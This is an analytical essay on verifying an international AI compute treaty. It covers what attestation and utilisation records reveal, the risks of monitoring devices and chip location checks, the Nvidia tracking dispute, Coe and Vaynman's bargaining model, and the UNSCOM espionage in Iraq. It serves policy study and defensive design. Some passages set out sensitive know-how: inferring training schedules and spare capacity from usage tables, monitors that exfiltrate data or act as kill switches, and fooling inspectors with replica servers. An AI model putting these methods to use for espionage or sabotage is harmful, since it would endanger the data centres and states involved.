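Workload attestations show whether the chips did what the inspected state says they did. In Daley's reference case, the secretariat receives narrowly specified records of chip use. The draft treaty would require far more. Before any run above 10²² operations, the state would have to give the Technical Body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computing required. The Technical Body could also ask for copies of the partly trained model. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from the site, and under another article, states will not gain access to models they did not train. It is unclear how that fits with the duty to pass everything to Washington and Beijing.

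Such access would mainly interest a thief. An attacker planning a strike could manage with a much less detailed record, such as a statement that a particular site is 70% of the way through a large run, though that statement would be out of date within days.

The monitoring state needs the records while a forbidden run is still going on, which is also when an attacker can make most use of them. Releasing them late would reduce that risk, but as Daley points out, a system that discovers the run only after someone has trained and copied the model gives the state no warning.

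### How harmless records add up

A year of similar reports reveals a good deal, even though a single one may reveal almost nothing. Daley argues that repeated attestations may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, even if each contains only totals. Patterns of outages and available chips may also show how reliable a country's computing is. Although this warning is based on reasoning rather than experiment, it is plausible.

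Suppose a company has two data centres, North with 20,000 H100s and South with 15,000. Each week it reports the average number of chips in use at each site, in thousands.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| South | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

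North normally uses 9,000 or 10,000 chips. In week 4 a new job started using about 9,000 more, and it ran until the end of week 9. That looks like a training run, and at 40% of the chips' peak speed it would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. In week 7 North's use fell by 8,000 chips and South's rose by the same number, so something probably broke at North and the company moved the work.

The outage reveals how much spare capacity the company has. South normally has about 9,000 spare chips, just enough to take over the training run but not North's ordinary work as well. An attacker who hit only North could expect the training run to continue but other customers' work to be disrupted.

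Suppose the pattern repeats from week 17, and the company announces new models in weeks 14 and 27. Runs seem to start every 13 weeks, and announcements seem to follow ten weeks later, so an analyst would expect the next run to start in week 30. Each weekly figure goes out of date within days, but the schedule could stay useful for a year. The analyst could be wrong, since a big customer's quarterly job might produce the same numbers. Daley expects a rival to compare such records with power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and equipment movements, any of which might show which explanation is right.

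Less frequent reports would conceal some of this. Averaged over four weeks, North's figures become 11.5, 16 and 11.5, and South's become 5.75, 8 and 5.75. The one-week outage is much harder to recognise, and the monitoring state can still account for all the computing because the total is unchanged. But a suspicious jump could also go unnoticed for up to a month.

Daley argues that the inspected state also has to consider what a rival might learn from old records with better tools. Harack and colleagues say that even detailed power data does not yet reliably reveal what kind of work a data centre is doing. A government that handed over such data for this reason would be assuming that the limitation will last as long as the rival keeps the files. Old records lose some of their value because companies replace their chips every few years and change how they train models. But a rival could still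 use them to estimate how often equipment fails, or how quickly the country assembled its computing power for an important project.

The table below compares the six kinds of data. The last column gives rough estimates, judging by how often the underlying facts change.

| Data | What the monitoring state receives | Compliance question | What it tells an attacker | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
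| Site and chip declarations | Addresses, chip types and numbers, serial numbers, connections | Do the chips match the list, and how much could they compute? | Where sites are and which ones matter | Addresses for years; chip numbers for months |
| Design information | Layout of buildings, halls, power and cooling | Is there a room, entrance or cable that inspectors don't know about? | What is hard to replace | Building plans for years; contents of halls for months |
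| On-site visits | A direct view of the hardware, the layout and daily routines | Is the declared hardware present and unaltered? | What is hard to replace, and how the site controls access | Layout for years; routines for weeks |
| Power and utilisation readings | Electricity use and the share of chips in use | Is there an undeclared site, or more computing than the state reported? | When an attack would hurt most and whether it worked | Single readings for hours; patterns for a year or more |
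| Network records | Amount and timing of traffic, or codes that identify its contents | Are the chips training a model, perhaps together with other sites? | Which sites matter and how systems connect | Traffic figures for hours or days; connections until a rebuild |
| Workload attestations | Evidence of what the chips computed, from totals to full code and data | Did the run match the declaration and stay within the limit? | Which site matters and when an attack would hurt most; for a thief, possibly the model itself | Progress reports for days; the rhythm of runs for a year or more |

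## Monitoring devices and chip location checks as a route to sabotage

Declarations and records can harm the inspected state only through what a rival learns from them, but a monitoring device could do harm directly, because one state designs it and the other has to install it among its most valuable computers. The device might secretly send out more data than the agreement allows. It might give false readings that hide a forbidden run or show one that never happened. It might also shut down the chips it is attached to, perhaps at the start of a war.

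The inspected state has to worry about spying and sabotage if the monitoring state builds the device, while the monitoring state has to worry about false readings if the inspected state builds it.

### What the equipment does, and who holds the keys

Many AI chips already have built-in attestation, which means they can produce signed statements about themselves. The maker puts a secret key in each chip and publishes what others need to check the chip's signatures. Aarne (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that such a statement can prove a chip is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. A related feature, confidential computing, can also show what code is running inside a protected part of the chip. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that Nvidia's version does not reveal where the chip is.

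The maker also normally holds the key that approves new firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. Anyone who relies on an attestation therefore relies on the maker, which is American for an Nvidia chip and Chinese for a Huawei chip.

A location check adds a measurement of time. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

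d ≤ c × t / 2

Here t is the time between sending the message and receiving the reply, and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.002 / 2 = 300 km away. The operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, provided the key is still inside the chip. Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. GPS would be less suitable, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, because it is easier to fake and its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the landmark method would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years.

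The resulting location is coarse because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delays. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for such checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles and may contain dozens of data centres.

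Nobody could aim a missile using only the result of a location check. A rival could still learn from it that a cluster had moved to another region, or confirm which chips were in the only large data centre nearby. The network connection needed for the check is a greater worry for a potential target of sabotage. A chip has to accept messages from outside to take part, and the operator of a military cluster may have disconnected the cluster from outside networks to keep such messages out.

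Network taps and power sensors are separate devices installed beside the chips. Even if the agreement lets a tap send out only cryptographic commitments, the tap still handles the traffic. The holder of its signing key can authenticate its readings, and anyone who controls its software can change what it does.

If chips are designed to stop working when their monitor fails, anyone who can disable the monitor can shut down the data centre. But if the chips keep working, the inspected state can break the monitor, blame a fault, and use the chips unmonitored for a time. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any check that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

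Some proposals combine location checks with enforcement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that could determine its own location and restrict its operation in a forbidden area, and *5G CATS* proposes building enforcement into an extra chip. Other researchers want to put a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Scher and Thiergart note that a strong enough version would make location checks unnecessary, since the processor could apply the rules wherever the chip was. A state could then keep the addresses of its sites secret, but all its chips would depend on these processors.

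### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

The United States and China are already arguing about this kind of equipment, though over export controls rather than a treaty. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in forbidden places. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It gave no public evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

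Nvidia denied the accusation. Within a week it added that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in. Even if the US government never misused them, a third country or a criminal could exploit them. But Nvidia's denial can't reassure a government that distrusts the company, and no general test can prove that a complex chip has no hidden function.

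In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill as untested and possibly infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, but not in writing, that the company could track its chips.

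On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers prove their chips' identity and location. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The US Commerce Department uses the software's records in audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026). The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than a single very large data centre may hold. Voltgrid News reports that only Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support the attestation involved, and that a well-resourced adversary might still be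 able to fake a chip's location.

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed from congressional leaders, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

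The sabotage risk from the Chip Security Act would depend largely on how the Commerce Department applied it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, or it could be periodic inspections, which would add nothing to the chip. The quoted passage requires a way to detect illegal diversion and does not mention remote shutdown. Chinese officials might reasonably reply that they can't tell from outside whether a chip that can detect diversion can also be shut down remotely.

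*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that export enforcement is a chance to test tools that a later AI agreement could use. The engineering lessons would probably carry over to such an agreement, but the trust may not. A cloud company will accept tracking in return for chips, as a server supplier in Malaysia says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). China would have to accept the same kind of tool after watching the United States use it for years to keep chips out of Chinese hands, and the United States would have to let Chinese equipment into American data centres.

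### Can two rivals trust the same device?

One proposed remedy is for both states to inspect devices chosen at random. They could order a single batch, take some of the devices apart together and install the rest, so that a manufacturer who planted a flaw would not know which devices would be inspected. If inspectors always recognise a planted flaw, examining 300 devices from a large batch gives them a 95% chance of finding one when 1% of the batch is affected, but only a 26% chance when 0.1% is affected.

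Recognising a flaw is the harder part. Researchers have demonstrated malicious changes that leave a chip's visible layout intact, and inspectors would probably miss them even with an electron microscope. They would also have to make sure nobody altered the devices later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests random visits to check registered devices for tampering, and logs of when each device was on, so that owners would have to explain any gaps.

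Such visits can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already sent to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A government could probably stage a more convincing deception.

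Open designs would let both states and independent experts study a device before anyone builds it. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for the security parts of AI chips, and for methods of checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design. They list both as research still to do. Without a way to check the chip, publishing the design shows only what the factory was supposed to make. The rest of a leading AI chip's design is also a trade secret, and chipmakers would have to adopt the new security parts. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

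States could avoid some of these problems by restricting what a device can send and receive. In a one-way optical link, one end has only a light source and the other only a detector. A monitor can report out through the link but nobody can send commands back, which is a strong defence against remote shutdown. The inspected state can also split the light and read an exact copy of everything that leaves. A dishonest monitor could still hide information in the timing of its reports, though the inspected state could counter this by passing them through its own equipment and releasing them in batches. A location check can't use the same link, because the chip has to receive a message before it can reply. Software updates would also need another route, perhaps a supervised visit.

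The inspected state could instead build the monitor itself. That would remove most of its fear of sabotage, but the monitoring state would then rely on its rival's equipment for evidence against that rival. The monitoring state could ask to take some of the devices apart, but it would then face the same difficulty of recognising a hidden flaw.

The most ambitious schemes avoid the need for any chip that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter, which contains no electronics, gives each state a copy of the same traffic. Each processes its copy on its own hardware and they compare the resulting codes, which should be identical. Both states need to trust only the splitters, cables and enclosures, which inspectors can examine much more easily than a processor. If the monitoring state's device sends anything except the expected code, the inspected state can see the difference. (Working out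 what the recorded traffic means is a separate task, for which the designers propose sealed facilities.)

These schemes are still mostly proposals. They need guards or cameras to stop either side from replacing the equipment, and they can't detect a data centre that nobody has declared. A cheating operator might also move data past the taps by radio or along power lines. When two codes differ, the states have to decide whether someone cheated or a component broke. Cheating becomes easy to excuse if they treat every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement would soon collapse if they treated every one as a violation.

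Most of these remedies also rely partly on deterrence. A monitoring state that hides something in a device could lose the agreement and its access to the rival's sites if it is caught. That risk should discourage long-term spying, since the inspected state has another chance to notice every month. It discourages sabotage less, because a hidden shutdown function needs to work only once, and a government about to start a war no longer cares much about losing the treaty.

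### Data centres already contain a rival's components

Most data centres already contain some of a rival's equipment, even without a monitoring device. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that Western AI data centres depend on some components from China. The report, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed. It also says that data centres are likely to be poorly defended against spying through side channels. Chinese companies depend on a rival's equipment too, since many of them run their AI on American-designed chips.

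This weakens the argument that a monitor would make an otherwise secure building vulnerable. A monitor may even be safer in one respect than an ordinary component such as a cooling pump. The inspected state knows who made the monitor and why, and can test it, guard it and restrict its connections, whereas few operators examine a pump that closely.

In other ways the monitor is a greater risk than a pump. Its maker knows it will be installed close to the chips at an important AI site, while a pump's maker may not know which building the pump will go to. An operator who becomes suspicious of a pump supplier can switch to another, but removing a monitor may break the agreement. If every declared site uses the same model of monitor, a single flaw, even an accidental one, could affect all of them at once.

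IAPS recommends that governments find out which components come from China and move their production to more trusted countries. If they do, the risk from those components will fall, and a rival's monitor will account for more of the remaining risk. In a military cluster whose owner already keeps foreign parts out, the monitor could be the only equipment designed by an enemy.

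## How much openness a state can afford: the bargaining model

Registers, floor plans and monitors all give a rival useful information, so a government considering an agreement has to decide how much exposure it can accept. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model that decision mathematically in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why states seldom make arms control agreements, even though arms races are expensive and a state could prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access. They think the main reason is the transparency–security tradeoff.

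### Two states and a decision about access

In the model, state A monitors and state B may arm. In each period they divide a set of disputed issues worth 1 in total. A either starts a conflict or offers B a share. B decides whether to admit A's monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and may then secretly invest in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A has a chance τ of detecting the attempt before the next period. A never detects an attempt that didn't happen.

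"Conflict" here means anything costly that A might do to stop B from growing stronger, including invasion, limited strikes, covert action, sanctions and arming in return. For compute, this would include bombing data centres or racing to build more of them.

W is the value of conflict to one state. The superscript names the state, and the subscript gives B's situation: newly armed (n), open to monitoring (o) or closed to it (c). The tradeoff enters the model through these values. If B opens up, A's value can rise and B's can fall, because inspectors may recruit informants or gather targeting intelligence.

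| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment arms B | 0.3 |
| k | Cost to B of one period's investment | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that hasn't yet succeeded | 0.2 without access |
| W_n^B | B's value from conflict once it is newly armed | 8 |
| W_c^A, W_c^B | Each state's value from conflict if B is closed | 5 and 2.5 |
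| W_o^A, W_o^B | Each state's value from conflict if B is open | Depends on τ |
| V_c^A, V_c^B | What each state gets with no deal | 5 and 2.5 |
| V_p^A, V_p^B | What each state gets if A catches B cheating and punishes it | Depends on τ |
| S | What a deal saves: the total value minus V_p^A and V_p^B | 2.5 |

The total value is 1/(1−δ), which is what 1 per period for ever is worth today. With δ at 0.9, it is 10.

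Without a deal, B arms and keeps the monitors out, and A may respond with conflict. B keeps them out to avoid giving A an advantage in the fight, not to conceal that it is arming, which A already expects. A state that turns inspectors away may therefore have no violation to hide, which is how Coe and Vaynman interpret Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s.

### The two conditions for a deal

If A's own intelligence is good enough, the two states can make a deal without any access. Otherwise B has to open up, and the deal has to meet two conditions. Coe and Vaynman call the first the transparency requirement:

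δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance that its investment works times the improvement in its position, minus the cost. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating. If A finds out, B loses S, the most that A could offer it for complying. A finds out if the investment succeeds, because B then reveals its new strength in order to bargain, or if the investment fails and the monitors detect it.

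The second is the security requirement:

1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1−λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

It is easier to read after subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by δ:

W_o^A + [λW_n^B + (1−λ)V_c^B − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

W_o^A is what A could get by exploiting its access and starting a conflict. The part in brackets is what B could get by expelling the monitors and arming openly. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking it, so a deal is possible only if those two amounts add up to no more than there is to share. More openness increases W_o^A, so A needs more from the deal to honor it, and less is left to keep B from leaving.

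If access gave A no military advantage, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however much B was tempted to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without the deal, and until then both states would save the cost of the arms race. In the model, negotiations therefore fail because monitors also learn things that give A a military advantage.

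### A worked example

Suppose access transfers s(τ − 0.2) of conflict value from B to A, so s measures how much military advantage A gains per unit increase in its ability to detect cheating. With the table's values, Coe and Vaynman's appendix implies conflict if there is no deal, so each state's no-deal value equals its conflict value. The transparency requirement is then τ ≥ (0.76 − 0.054s)/(1.575 − 0.27s), and the security requirement is τ ≤ 0.2 + 0.906/s.

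| s | Lowest τ that deters B from cheating | Highest τ that B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.65 | Only just |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.50 | No |

When s is 2 and τ is 0.65, A could get 5.9 from conflict and B could get about 4.1 by expelling the monitors and arming. Together these are just under the 10 available. When s is 3, A needs a τ of 0.78 to deter cheating, and that much access would raise what it could get from conflict to about 6.7. The two states would then need 10.8 between them, more than is available. No deal is possible once s exceeds about 2.07.

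These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can determine whether a deal is possible. If conflict with a closed B were worth 4.5 to A instead of 5, a deal would be possible even with s at 3, for any τ between 0.43 and 0.67. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, similarly argues that such a race is so likely to end in war or loss of control that states would accept a relatively high risk of revealing secrets to avoid it. In the model, too, states accept more risk when the alternative to a deal is worse, but both governments would have to believe that the race was that dangerous.

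Raising λ has the opposite effect. If B's chance of success in each period goes from 0.3 to 0.35, the range for s = 1 shrinks from 0.54–1 to 0.73–0.83, and at 0.4 it disappears. (Coe and Vaynman assume short periods in which λ is small, so the example exaggerates how quickly B could arm.)

In AI, growing compute could push λ up over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a country secretly restarted, the faster it would reach the frontier and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's example, the two can sustain cooperation through month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out the security risk from what it reveals, which Coe and Vaynman count instead. If both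 are right, a long pause would need more openness as it went on, while the inspected state could safely offer less.

### Which data centres would be hard to open

According to Coe and Vaynman, the severity of the tradeoff depends on what the agreement limits and on the state being inspected. Inspectors have to look harder for something small, quick to build or similar to what the agreement allows. They also learn more if the state keeps other secrets in the same place or publishes little about itself.

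By these standards, s should be low for a well-known commercial data centre and high for a military cluster or a small site that depends on secrecy for protection. It would also be high for a commercial data centre that does military work, since an inspector checking a training run might learn which halls the armed forces rely on.

Like Harack and colleagues, *The Manhattan Trap* suggests keeping military hardware apart from the largest training clusters. It also argues that monitoring the construction of huge data centres would reveal nothing new. That seems right for their locations, but not for their layout or workload. The paper accepts that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or complete one with far less computing.

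In the model's terms, a low threshold raises s because it brings in small and military clusters. Exempting the military clusters would reduce s but also reduce τ.

In a reciprocal agreement, each state is both A and B. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in their appendix and find that no deal is possible if the tradeoff is too severe for either state. An agreement that Washington could accept might therefore still fail because it revealed too much about China.

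### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations, one of them between the two world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties, signed in 1922 and 1930, limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty expected them to notice a large one. In the worked example, A could do without access if its own intelligence had at least a 48% chance of detecting an attempt to cheat.

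The great powers also discussed armies and air forces, but agreed on no limits. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to military ones. Inspectors could have dealt with both problems. The Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked.

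But Britain would not accept inspections at home. Some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised under the Locarno treaty to protect France from a German attack, and the French might stop believing the promise if they saw how little Britain had. The United States feared that inspections would show Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

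The United States worried about helping an attacker, while Britain worried about looking weak. A government with fewer working AI chips than its rivals think it has would have the same reason as Britain to keep inspectors out.

This is good evidence for the theory, because the same governments in the same years limited the weapons they could count from outside and refused to limit those that needed inspections. British cabinet papers also give the exposure of secrets as a reason. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for another explanation, that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive. However, the evidence covers a single period, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves.

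A compute agreement that limits the number or size of very large data centres would be something like the naval treaties, since satellites can count the buildings and estimate their power. One that limits training runs would be more like a limit on air forces. Harack and colleagues argue that states can't verify such rules from outside, because the same general-purpose hardware can do both permitted and forbidden work.

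### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) focus on technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access if the uses look alike. If the technology is widespread, that access reveals more about things other than the technology, because inspectors will find it near other weapons and in factories that could make weapons in wartime.

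They classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. The prospects for agreement were best for technologies with few roles and clearly different civilian and military forms, such as long-range missiles after about 1970. When a technology had different civilian and military forms but many roles, as with warships and aircraft, states relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see.

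By contrast, civilian and military nuclear plants looked alike, so states needed intrusive inspections. They could accept these inspections because the plants revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the technical data could help an adversary target the nuclear facilities themselves.

They call the remaining combination, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread, a "dead zone". Five cases fall into it: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since about 1970. The only agreement states reached on any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal system for verifying compliance.

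The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American space shuttle to count as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such questions, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed could create an unacceptable risk.

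Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and conclude that efforts to control it will face insurmountable challenges. They suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess, but a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

Their conclusion applies less clearly to compute than to military AI. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so they did not test their theory on anything like an AI chip. They also envision an agreement that would require inspectors to tell military AI from civilian AI, perhaps by examining its code. A rule that covered every training run above a certain size would not require inspectors to know the model's purpose.

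Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the interwar period. Governments could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Such a ban would have been much easier to check but very costly to the economy. The reference case would cost less because it allows large runs if the state declares them and lets others monitor them.

This would make compute easier to monitor but no less widespread. Inspectors would still see whatever else the armed forces and companies were doing with their chips. If the dividing line is the size of a run, compute probably belongs with warships and aircraft, where agreements were possible but states restricted inspections or avoided them. *The Manhattan Trap* applies Vaynman and Volpe's two tests and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that states are unlikely to control AI in general but could control the development of superintelligence. It predicts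 that this work will stand out from most civilian AI, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because nobody has built it.

The two papers give different reasons why the superpowers failed to freeze their long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit them in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it was because the superpowers had begun to put the missiles in underground silos, where nobody could confuse them with space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states could make compute easier to monitor by building differently, for example by confining large training runs to dedicated data centres.

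### Openness is more than one number

The formal model measures openness only by τ, so a given chance of detection always gives the monitoring state the same military advantage. In practice, that advantage depends on how the monitoring works. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to measure the intensity of verification, notes that verification tools are not all equal.

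Suppose two sets of checks both give A a 65% chance of detecting cheating. One includes floor plans and frequent visits, and has an s of 3. The other uses sealed instruments that report very little, and has an s of 1. The first transfers 1.35 of conflict value to A, and the second 0.45. B can tolerate a loss of at most about 0.91, so only the second set is acceptable.

Harack and colleagues say the tradeoff depends on how specific the revealed information is. A check that showed only whether the state had complied might involve no tradeoff. They think states could manage the tradeoff for most of the AI agreements they examine. An article in Lawfare is optimistic partly because inspectors notice and remember things they weren't sent to look for, while programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the check requires.

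Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1987 missile treaty partly to new inspection procedures that revealed less, and they suggest using a third party that would report only whether a state had complied. This would remove the tradeoff if both states trusted the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret. But a rival might infiltrate the third party, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. The technical secretariat in the reference case would face the same risk.

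The model also treats exposure as temporary. When B closes itself to monitoring, its value from conflict returns to its earlier level. This is roughly true of information that soon goes out of date, but not of addresses and floor plans. B can't undo its first declaration by expelling the inspectors, so that declaration may be more dangerous than it is in the formula. But once the rival has the information, protecting it is less of a reason for B to leave the agreement.

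### Domestic politics as the rival explanation

Other writers blame domestic politics for the failures of arms control. *Politics Over Promise*, an article on the domestic obstacles, appeared after a decade when negotiators failed to place significant limits on strategic nuclear weapons. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, argues that opponents of any constraint on American power have deliberately eroded the expertise and political support that arms control needs. It adds that some supporters of arms control unintentionally help these opponents by assuming that the only agreements that can win approval at home are ones other countries would reject.

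Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult largely because of the tradeoff. Hawks demand monitoring strict enough to deter cheating, and the other state refuses because that monitoring would expose too much. The interwar record partly supports them, because general domestic opposition to arms control would not explain why the same governments accepted limits on ships but rejected them for aircraft.

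Politics better explains when states make agreements. According to Coe and Vaynman's own account of the 1987 treaty, Soviet leaders came to believe that their armed forces had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The tradeoff can therefore seem more or less severe depending on who is judging it. According to New Books Network's summary of her later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

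Better-designed monitoring would give governments one less reason to refuse a compute agreement. But a government that objects to international oversight of AI in principle, as the US seemed to in its reported plans for the G20, could refuse even if inspectors learned nothing of military value.

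## Weapons inspectors and espionage in Iraq, 1991–1999

Iraq had good reason to worry about what inspectors learned. From 1991 to 1998 the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for banned weapons. American intelligence officers used its access to eavesdrop on the Iraqi armed forces and President Saddam Hussein's guards. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed many of the guards' offices and barracks. The people involved disagreed about how much the bombers had learned from the inspectors.

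The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and to help the International Atomic Energy Agency with the nuclear programme. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War and accepted the inspectors under threat, and nobody inspected the United States in return. A reciprocal compute agreement would differ on both points, so the case is more useful for showing how information can leak from an inspectorate than for estimating how often it would.

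### Why the inspectors needed spies

The original plan required little intelligence, because Iraq would declare everything it had and the inspectors would tag and destroy it. But Iraq hid much of it. David Kay, who led early searches for the nuclear programme, says in the Frontline television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that he would probably have found nothing without satellite photographs and other intelligence.

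The United Nations had no spy planes or trained photo analysts, so the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, and UNSCOM recruited analysts from national governments. One was Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who later became a chief inspector. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 people served with UNSCOM over seven years. Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) reports that at least 40 countries besides the United States contributed, and that Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

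Some inspectors stayed on their own governments' payrolls, according to a Boston Globe report quoted in Green Left's *Spies in UNSCOM*. Such inspectors go home after their postings remembering what the buildings looked like. Kay called the arrangement "a bargain with the devil" because intelligence agencies would sooner or later use the access for their own missions. Ritter told Frontline that he once found signs of suspicious activity on behalf of the United States and reported them to Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman and its senior American. He said Duelfer advised him to stop investigating because it was a matter of national security.

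Governments also gained information when UNSCOM asked for help interpreting its data. Ritter was unhappy with the CIA's analysis of the U-2 photographs, so he took the photographs to Israel with the permission of UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus. Israeli analysts could add who worked in a building or what cargo had gone into it. In return, Israel, which had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, saw detailed American photographs of Iraq.

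Keiger (2006) argues that UNSCOM's crucial weakness was that it lacked its own intelligence and verification capabilities, which let Iraq defy it and question its impartiality. Keiger finds the same weakness in the Allied commission that supervised Germany's disarmament in the 1920s. The British and French governments viewed that commission more favourably at the time.

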